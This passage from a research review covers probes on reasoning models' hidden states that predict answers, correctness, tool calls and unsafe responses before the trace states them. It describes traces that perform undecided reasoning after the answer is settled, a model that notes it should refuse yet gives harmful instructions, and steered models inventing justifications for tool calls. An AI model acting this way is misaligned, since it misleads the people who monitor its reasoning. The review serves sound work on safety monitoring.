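Reading more of the trace improved accuracy only modestly, if at all. For Llama, accuracy between the point before the first token and the end of the trace rose from 60.0% to 69.4% on AQuA and from 69.1% to 70.9% on Cn-k12, but fell from 76.4% to 75.9% on Olympiad. Afzal and colleagues also used a correlation method called SVCCA to measure how closely the hidden states at each stage resembled those at the end. The early states were closer to the final ones on Olympiad and Cn-k12, the two datasets where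 reading further had hardly helped. This fits the idea that the model represents much of the relevant information early on for those problems.

BERT sometimes beat the probe. On Mistral's AQuA answers, it was ahead at 10% of the trace and from 60% to 90%. Mistral's failed attempts often included a remark that the answer options must contain a mistake, and a text classifier can learn to spot such remarks.

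In the experiments by David and by Afzal and colleagues, the model always picked its most probable next token, so each question had one fixed outcome, which a sufficiently good predictor could in principle work out from the question alone. With the usual random sampling, part of the outcome isn't yet determined at the start. A forecast this early could help a developer decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, but it can't detect mistakes the model makes later.

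### Stopping a run early

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they have found it, and a probe that estimates whether an answer is right can be used to stop them sooner. Zhang and colleagues cut off each of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces for the 500 MATH test questions at the first answer whose estimated probability of being right passed a threshold. Full traces were 88.6% accurate. A threshold of 0.85 reduced token use by about 24% and gave 88.2% accuracy, a difference of two questions. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe method was 87.4% accurate, while stopping every run after a fixed number of answers was about 82.5% accurate for the same number of tokens.

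This is good evidence that the model's extra checking is often unnecessary and that a probe can find where to stop. The saving might be somewhat smaller on live runs, because Zhang and colleagues worked from complete traces, whereas a live system would find the end of a chunk only after the next one had begun. They also compared thresholds on the test questions themselves.

Stopping after a fixed number of answers is also a fairly weak baseline. David describes HALT-CoT, a method that needs no probe and stops when the model's probabilities for the next answer are concentrated enough. It saves 15–30% of tokens on GSM8K and keeps accuracy within about 0.4 points of the full trace. Comparing it with a probe on the same model and questions would show whether reading hidden states adds anything.

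An even simpler method is to limit the length of the reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) ended the thinking phase of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after a set number of tokens. On both GSM8K and MATH, 256 tokens were enough for at least 95% of the model's uncapped accuracy. The MATH result is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the necessary budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens and the uncapped accuracy was only 62.5%. The model could also continue working in its visible answer after the cut. Still, on easy problems, a probe should have to beat a short fixed limit before it is credited with saving tokens.

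Predicting success partway through isn't enough to allow early stopping, because the model may not have an answer yet. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama-3.1-8B during its Olympiad solutions and told it to answer immediately. Halfway through, only 28 of 100 forced answers matched the answer it gave when uninterrupted. At 99% of the way through, 57 did. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping only where the model has already written an answer. On multiple-choice questions, a probe can directly predict which option the model will choose.

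### Checking individual steps

A long solution can contain a wrong step well before it reaches an answer. Developers often look for such steps with a process reward model, a separate language model that reads the text and scores each step. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a probe for the same task. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have 1.5 to 8 billion.

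The probe is much more elaborate than a linear one. It takes the hidden states from all layers for each token, compresses them, passes them through its own small Transformer, averages over the tokens of the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Ni and colleagues trained it mainly on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. Either another language model or the model that wrote the solutions labelled the steps. Self-labelling worked about as well as using the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so such a probe can be built without a larger model to label the data.

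They scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged steps are wrong as the method flags more steps. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores roughly the share of all steps that are wrong, so these scores tend to be lower than AUROC scores. This table compares the probe with the best reward model in each case. "Other" covers planning problems and general knowledge, which were absent from the probe's training data.

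| Model | Probe, mathematics | Reward model, mathematics | Probe, other | Reward model, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.558 | 0.532 |

The probe's largest lead is on Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, when the model writes short, clearly separated steps. Its results on real reasoning traces are mixed. For Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.535 on GSM8K, while a reward model scored 0.930. Ni and colleagues describe the thinking-mode results as competitive or better on both kinds of problem, but this overstates the probe's performance on math for the largest model.

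A step checker can steer a run in progress. In beam search, the model keeps five partial solutions, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five that the checker rates best out of the resulting 25. With Qwen3-8B, the best of four versions of the probe clearly beat the better of two reward models, with a final accuracy of 76.6% compared with 71.6%, but the worst version reached only 70.0%. Ni and colleagues ran this experiment only with thinking switched off.

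For a reasoning model in thinking mode, they tested a simpler use, sampling ten complete solutions and keeping the one with the best score. A single sample from Qwen3-1.7B was right 52.8% of the time. Choosing with the probe raised this to 60.6%, but so did choosing with MaxProb, a score that uses the probabilities the model gave its own tokens and needs no training. The best reward model reached 63.0%. The probe did better than MaxProb on mathematics (68.4% against 64.2%) and worse on general knowledge (48.9% against 55.3%).

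Probes and reward models may work best together. On MATH steps from Qwen3-8B, one version of the probe scored 0.529, a reward model scored 0.586, and a simple combination of the two scored 0.613. The probe therefore seems to detect some errors that the reward model misses. *ReProbe* also reports that the probe runs 2.6 to 25 times faster than the reward models, so it may be worth using even where it only matches their scores.

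*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes another step checker, which reads the activations of individual attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer. The checker's predicted confidence is used to help choose the next reasoning step. The paper reports gains on both ordinary models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

### Estimating how far along a trace is

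A progress probe estimates what share of the trace the model has written. This differs from predicting success, since a trace can be 90% complete and wrong, but it could show a user how long to wait. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, generated about 25,000 mathematics traces with each of three small reasoning models. They divided every trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. For example, token 3,500 belongs to the fourth part of a 10,000-token trace, but would belong to the second part if the trace ran to 20,000 tokens.

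The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best probe, at a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, missed by about 1.1 parts on average. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 25% on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, where a progress estimate would be most useful. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had kept these traces out of the training data.

A probe could estimate how much of a trace is complete by counting the tokens written so far and assuming a typical length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that divides the current position by the average length of traces on the same dataset. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points on average and the baseline by 18.5. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 19.2 and 23.7. On long traces, the best DeepScaleR probe only tied with the baseline, at about 32 points each. The best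 Qwen3-4B probe had an error of 13.7 points on long traces, against 36.7 for its baseline, but this comparison used only 40 traces.

Some of the error is unavoidable because the model doesn't always take the same number of tokens to finish from a given point. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues continued a trace eight times from the same point, the progress implied by each continuation differed from the average by 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B. These differences are well below the probes' errors on ordinary-length traces, so the estimates could be more accurate.

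They also trained the models to write progress estimates into the trace. The best version of Qwen3-4B was off by about 16 points on mathematics, compared with 24 for the average-length baseline. On logic and spatial puzzles, the baseline was more accurate, with an error of about 9 points compared with 16 for the model. For now, a progress display on unfamiliar tasks might be more accurate if it used a record of how long similar runs took.

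### Runs that never finish

Some runs hit the token limit before the model finishes reasoning. Oladri and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of them right, compared with 11.5% of the 87 it did not finish. On the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, it got all 11 that it finished right and none of the other 19.

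Finished runs on the older problems took about 4,100 tokens each, so the unfinished ones used roughly 65% of all the tokens. A probe that could detect early that a run won't finish would save a lot of computation and predict most failures.

To test for such a signal, Oladri and colleagues ran the 200 problems again and recorded hidden states during the first 300 tokens. This time the model finished 124. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers at token 150. The best, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across the five test folds. Probes on layer 16 at nine positions between tokens 50 and 300 scored between 0.561 and 0.615, and did not improve as the trace went on.

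Their baseline used seven features that need no hidden states, such as repeated phrases and the model's uncertainty about its next token. It scored between 0.533 and 0.595. The probe scored higher at eight of the nine positions, by 0.035 on average. If the probe had no real advantage, an average lead this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), just above the usual 5% cutoff. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that 200 problems are too few to confirm the effect.

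Their scoring also makes a probe with no information look slightly predictive. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.45 became 0.55. With this many runs, such a probe would average between 0.53 and 0.58, depending on whether they made the replacement before or after averaging over the folds. The best of 28 such probes would score higher than that average.

The problem number is probably a better predictor than the probe. AIME problems are numbered 1 to 15 and tend to get harder. In the first set of runs, problems 11 to 15 accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished runs and 18 of the 113 finished ones. Flagging only those problems would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.47 − 0.16) / 2 ≈ 0.66. Oladri and colleagues report that problem number correlates with finishing (r = 0.43), but they don't include it in their baseline.

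It is also unclear how common the failure would be in normal use. Oladri and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable token, which DeepSeek advises against for its R1 models because it can cause endless repetition. They did not repeat the runs with the amount of randomness DeepSeek recommends, or with a second model.

Even taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.61 is too low to justify stopping runs. If the probe's scores for finished and unfinished runs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that stopped 38 of the 76 runs that never finished would also stop about 43 (about 35%) of the 124 that did. Most of those 43 would have reached the right answer.

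## Can a probe tell what the model will answer or do before the text says so?

A probe can often predict a model's answer or action before the trace states it, and sometimes before the trace begins. This works best when the model could have chosen without reasoning, as on exam questions that test recall. On problems that require a calculation, a probe may be able to read the answer only when the model is about to write it.

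### Easy and hard exam questions

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, which usually requires several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, attention probes and forced answers both predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. The better probes beat guessing even while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

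They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as though it were undecided. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final choice a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed.

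To compare models and datasets, Boppana and colleagues define a performativity rate. They fit smooth curves to the accuracy of the probe and the monitor, measure both slopes in each twentieth of the trace, and average the difference:

performativity rate = |average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the trace has length 1, the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, and the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, so the rate is 0.45. They also calculated the rate with forced answers in place of the probe:

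| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate can be near zero even when the probe is well ahead of the monitor. If the probe rose from 60% to 90% while the monitor rose from 40% to 70%, the rate would be zero, although the probe was 20 points ahead throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA Diamond means that the probe and monitor improved at almost the same pace. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate on hard questions is still about half the rate on easy ones.

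The gap on easy questions is also wider because the monitor was told not to solve them itself. A second model allowed to solve MMLU questions could often predict R1's choice without reading any of the trace, because both models would usually be right. The gap shows that the trace has not yet stated an answer, but another model might still guess it.

Questions that the model gets wrong are a better test, because a probe that had only learned to solve the questions would disagree with the model on them. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained the same kind of attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe chose the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. These readings come from throughout the trace, including points after the model had named its choice.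 But even before the trace mentioned any option letter, the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. So the probe seems to read the model's own answer, and it can do so early.

### Larger and smaller models

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose with model size:

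| Model size (parameters) | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1 itself) | 88.0% |

For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply in the second half of the trace. For the three middle sizes, accuracy stayed roughly flat and then rose late. R1's probe was accurate almost immediately. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for the smaller models, especially early in the trace. A likely explanation is that larger models can recall more answers directly, so they have less to work out on the same question.

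R1 differs from the smaller models in training as well as size. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while they learned by imitating its traces. Training the probes was also unreliable. Probes on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model could not predict the answer at all, and those on the 32-billion-parameter model had similar problems. The modest differences among the middle sizes may therefore reflect how well the probes trained.

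Han and colleagues found no early signal in the 7-billion-parameter model. A quarter of the way through its MMLU-Redux traces, their probe was 29.4% accurate, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. By the end, it was 91.5% accurate. However, their probe read only the latest 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe could use all the tokens up to that point. If the model represents its answer mostly at a few early tokens, a 64-token window will soon move past them.

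### Does "wait" mark a real change?

Reasoning traces are full of remarks such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". These are less common when a probe indicates that the model's answer is already settled, which suggests they are not only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In those traces, 2.0% of steps contained a backtrack, a realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

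The rates don't support the abstract's stronger claim that such moments occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe shows large shifts. If both groups of R1 traces averaged the same number of steps, about a quarter of the inflections would fall in the traces where the probe was confident throughout. Question difficulty could also explain some of the difference, since hard questions should produce both more reconsidering and less confident probes.

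They found no consistent link between when a model reconsidered and when its answer probabilities shifted. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, then checked the next ten steps for reconsideration. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, and gpt-oss-120b reconsidered after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for gpt-oss-120b. The results also changed substantially when they varied the window length or the size of the shift. A "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model is unsure about the question, and it doesn't reliably show when the model's answer changed.

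### New questions and early stopping

Boppana and colleagues used probes they had trained on MMLU-Redux to predict answers on GPQA Diamond without retraining. The probes needed no new outputs because both datasets label their answers A to D. Averaged over the trace, the best layer's probe predicted R1's final choice with 67.8% accuracy and gpt-oss-120b's with 50.7%. Further training on 19 GPQA questions raised these figures by only 0.01 and 0.21 points.

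For R1, the probe's accuracy drops from 88.0% on MMLU-Redux to 67.8% on GPQA, but the drop may not be entirely due to the probe. On a hard question, the model often hasn't reached its final answer early in the trace, so even an ideal probe would miss it. Training a probe on GPQA would show how much accuracy is lost by moving to a new dataset, but 198 questions are too few to train one well.

The same probes can end a run early. When the leading option passes a set probability, the system stops the model and returns that option. For R1, a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux cut token use by 68%, and an 80% threshold on GPQA Diamond cut it by half. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The main reported savings are up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. The probabilities were well calibrated for R1 on both datasets but too high for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond.

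Forced answers on MMLU-Redux were already accurate at the start of the trace, so the saving there is less impressive than it looks. Switching reasoning off would have saved even more. A probe can be used to identify which questions need the reasoning, which matters more when easy and hard questions are mixed together. Unlike the early stopping that Zhang and colleagues tested, this method works only with a fixed list of options.

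### Deciding whether to use a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service or a music player, and they often reason first about whether to do so. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict this decision in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL, which both include requests that the available tools can't fulfil.

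Probes reading the hidden state just before the first reasoning token had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The AUROC then fell, reaching its lowest point about 5% of the way through the trace, and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The first prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. For a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC fell and recovered in the same way.

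Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty before the model settles again. It could also come from where the probes read. The last token of the prompt and the last token of the reasoning play the same role in every run, while the token 5% of the way through could be any word. Single-token probes also did badly at arbitrary positions in R1's traces. An attention probe over the whole prefix would help separate these explanations, because it could still use the state from before the reasoning.

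A probe could also score well before reasoning starts, even if the model hasn't made a decision in any strong sense, by recognising features of the prompt that usually lead to a tool call. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and BFCL's two kinds of request come from separate collections. A classifier trained on the prompts' text would show how much of the probe's score such features could explain.

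To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They took the average hidden state before reasoning in runs that ended with a tool call, subtracted the average for runs that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference v to the model's hidden states:

h′ = h + αv

Subtracting the vector instead discourages tool calls. This table gives the share of 100 runs in each setting that switched decision at the greatest strength tested:

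| Model | When2Call, discouraged | When2Call, encouraged | BFCL, discouraged | BFCL, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. But the disturbance was large. Setting α = 1 would move the average no-tool state to the average tool state, and the table uses α = 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. The researchers also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its trace. The experiment shows that this direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was fixed before the reasoning started.

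Steering usually lengthened the trace. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the average length rose from 537 to 741 tokens in runs where steering stopped the model from calling a tool, and from 208 to 477 in runs where it did not.

The new traces often contained poor arguments for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes. They agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering newly induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those rested on invented facts, settings or user intentions. Someone reading such a trace would see an argument for the tool call but no sign that steering had caused it.

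### Predicting unsafe answers

For safety monitoring, it is more useful to predict whether a model will comply with a harmful request. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied this in open reasoning models that had received extra training on science and mathematics problems, which can weaken earlier safety training. In one trace, the model noted that a request was illegal and that it should refuse, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

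They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write a response from that point. Each safety benchmark's own classifier then labelled the response safe or unsafe. They compressed the last layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence to 50 numbers and gave these to a linear probe.

They scored the methods by F1 on the safe responses, a figure that is high only if a method finds most of the safe responses and raises few false alarms. These are the results for s1.1-7B with traces of up to 500 tokens:

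| Benchmark | Probe | Best text method | Random guessing at the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

The text methods in this table were GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned text classifier and the benchmarks' own harmfulness classifiers. In a smaller comparison on 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who saw none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as trace length.

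The probe's advantage was less clear on two models trained on R1's traces. On StrongReject, the probe had the higher F1, at 56.3 against 44.0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 58.0 against 52.4 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. By the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, a text classifier scored about the same as the probe on the first model (53.2 against 52.7) and beat it on the second (61.1 against 54.2). Chan and colleagues' claim that the probe outperforms all text-based methods holds only for some models and measures.

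After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could also predict whether a response written up to 50 sentences later would be safe. The model might have given the same kind of response at both points, in which case the probe only had to detect which kind it would have given after 20 sentences. The prediction is still useful because a developer could stop the run up to 50 sentences sooner.

### The shape of the probe's readings

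Reading a probe at every token produces a curve, whose shape may contain information that a single reading misses. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this curve a probe trajectory. The paper tests probe trajectories on seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly for predicting harmful responses.

At each layer, a small neural network converts every token's hidden state into a new vector. The probe then keeps the largest value seen so far in each entry:

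z_t = max(z_1, …, z_t), entry by entry

Suppose the vectors for three tokens are (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). The running maximum is (0.2, 0.9) after the first token and (0.7, 0.9) after the second and third. A final classifier combines the running maxima from the layers into a probability. This probability can fall even though the maxima cannot, because the classifier may give some entries negative weights.

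This keeps the curve steady enough to use, whereas single-token readings changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, probes that used the maximum over the text predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 0.925. Averaging over tokens gave 0.913, and reading only the last token gave 0.720. Three language models that judged the same traces from their text scored between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the judge and the model.

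Much of this success may come from recognising harmful requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got nearly the same results when they trained probes on existing labelled texts, each placed in a prompt asking whether the text was harmful. For Qwen3-14B, these probes scored 0.959, compared with 0.972 for probes trained on the model's actual behaviour. A probe can learn from the labelled texts what harmful content looks like, but not when this particular model will refuse. Chan and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because every request in it was harmful.

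Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the curve, such as its average, trend, variability and final level. They compared it with the ordinary probe in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70, the second classifier scored 0.217 higher on average. It gave little improvement where the ordinary probe was already good.

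Some of the largest gains are over ordinary probes that ranked cases backwards. On Aegis, a second safety dataset, the ordinary probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would give 0.693. A curve classifier trained on Aegis scored 0.933, well above what reversal alone would give. One trained on the original dataset scored 0.802 on Aegis.

The results are weakest when the text is misleading. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace and the response differed in harmfulness, for example when a harmless-looking trace led to a harmful answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, the ordinary probe and the curve each caught only about 40% of the harmful responses in these cases. The curve did slightly better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

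Predictions of a harmful response kept improving as the trace went on, while predictions of a wrong mathematical answer were nearly as good after 5% of the trace as at the end. The early mathematics signal may mostly reflect how hard the question is, as with the four-token predictions in David's experiment. Harmfulness was more closely related to where the curve ended, while mathematical errors were more closely related to how much it fluctuated.

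### Answers that appear only as the model writes them

Controlled arithmetic gives a very different picture. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine ordinary language models short problems such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models learned from three worked examples to write the solution in a fixed order. They restated the equations, worked out B = 5, substituted it into the first equation and finished with A = 6. Every problem of a given type had the same layout, so Kudo and colleagues could train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000, and no sum appeared in both sets.

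Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its solution, the best probe identified A with 17.9% accuracy and B with 50.5%. During the solution, both figures rose to 97% or more. The probe for each value first passed 90% in the equation where the model wrote that value, and accuracy rose only a few tokens before the digit appeared.

The pattern was similar in the other models. Before reasoning, accuracy for A was between 17.8% and 26.0%, and exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models. The 17.8% is probably the share of the most common answer, so those five probes had most likely learned nothing about the problem. When Kudo and colleagues copied hidden states between problems, states from the written solution often changed the final answer, while states from the problem statement rarely did.

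Han and colleagues found something similar in puzzles where a model follows a chain of rules to one of several named candidates. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its steps and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. Sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, a probe could identify that answer 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before.

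A probe like this might detect the next name the model will write rather than the answer it will choose. To separate the two on these puzzles, Han and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, against 23.4% for guessing. A second probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same states, did only slightly better than guessing, at 22.1% against 18.6%.

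Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MMLU gave the opposite result: the final choice was easier to read than the next option letter at points where the two differed. The probe for the final choice beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23. The probe for the final choice was therefore not just reading ahead by a few words.

### Why the results differ

The best explanation is that a probe can find an answer early only if the model can produce it early. The contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond is good evidence for this, because the model, the probe and the four answer letters stay the same while the questions get harder. The five models that Ballon and colleagues tested got most GPQA Diamond questions wrong without reasoning, so a probe probably can't often find the correct answer at the start. On the rule puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% without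 writing any steps, compared with 17.9% for guessing.

Kudo and colleagues give a similar account of a forum post in which Cox (2025) tried to predict answers from the end of the prompt. Cox's probes worked well on sports questions, which a model can answer from memory, but poorly on logical deduction. In the later *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that instruction-following models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

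A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it must write out an intermediate result and read it back. This limit can't fully explain the arithmetic results. Adding 2 and 3 takes one step, yet B was readable only about half the time before the solution began. This may be because the worked examples taught the models that B's value would come later in a fixed place, so computing it sooner was of little use.

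How well a probe predicts an answer also depends on the kind of answer. Whether the model calls a tool or refuses a request depends largely on what the prompt contains, and the probe has to separate only two outcomes, so even a moderate signal in the hidden states will produce a good AUROC. The value of A is one of ten digits, and the prompt doesn't give it as an answer, so the hidden states may contain no signal about it until the model has done the sum.

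No experiment has yet isolated these causes. The arithmetic and MMLU studies differ in their models, probes, reading positions and length of reasoning as well as their tasks. Han and colleagues tried to run two models on both the rule puzzles and MMLU with the same probe, but the probes for the next name failed to train properly on the puzzles, so they had no valid comparison.

A probe can also be confident before the model commits to an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) treats commitment as the point where a model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe on R1 rose to 90% for an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Even with a well-calibrated probe, a developer who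 stopped the model at 90% would get some errors of this kind.

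## How do we know the probe reads the model's state and not just the text?

A probe can score well without detecting anything about how the run is going, and each way this can happen needs its own test. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the probe detects how difficult the question is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared right and wrong runs of the same question, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 fell to chance.

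Hidden states depend only on the question and the trace so far, so they contain no information that the text lacks. But they can contain results that the model has already computed and another reader would have to work out from the text. The useful comparison is therefore between the probe and a reader that has the text but not the model's computation.

### Control labels

A large enough probe with enough training data can memorise almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an older language model, with probes that named each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. A probe can only learn them word by word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

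selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network also memorised most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

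*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, which makes pure memorising the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5% on random tags although the paper's other tests pointed to high selectivity, and questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the hidden states, so that labels that take a lot of memorising score worse.

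Labels in reasoning traces belong to steps or whole runs, so it makes less sense to give words random labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas based their controls on positions instead. Their probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Early states do this more often than late ones. One control gave each position in the chain a random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in different questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for random labels and 0.55 for shuffled labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53.

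Position therefore explains little of the result. But both controls break the link between question and label, so a probe that had only learned which questions have many successful states would still beat them. Questions do differ in this way. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), an earlier study of GSM8K, found that when a chain that ended in a right answer is compared with one that ended in a wrong answer, the right one has the higher share of successful states 82% of the time.

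### Words and length

To test whether a probe adds anything to the words, researchers can train a text classifier on the same prefixes and labels. The classifier needs to be strong, because a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model could beat a small classifier only because the larger model extracts more information from the text. For a tougher comparison, researchers can give the trace to a second capable model and train a probe on that model's hidden states.

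Even simpler baselines can outperform probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares two kinds of probe with a rule based on length. Both probes scored below the rule in all 20 runs, even though one was trained on more than 500 of the test traces.

The same paper uses regression to remove the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and answer length from another probe's scores before calculating the AUROC. This is a good check, but it can't account for features the researchers didn't measure, or fully remove the effects of those they measured imperfectly.

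### The difficulty of the question

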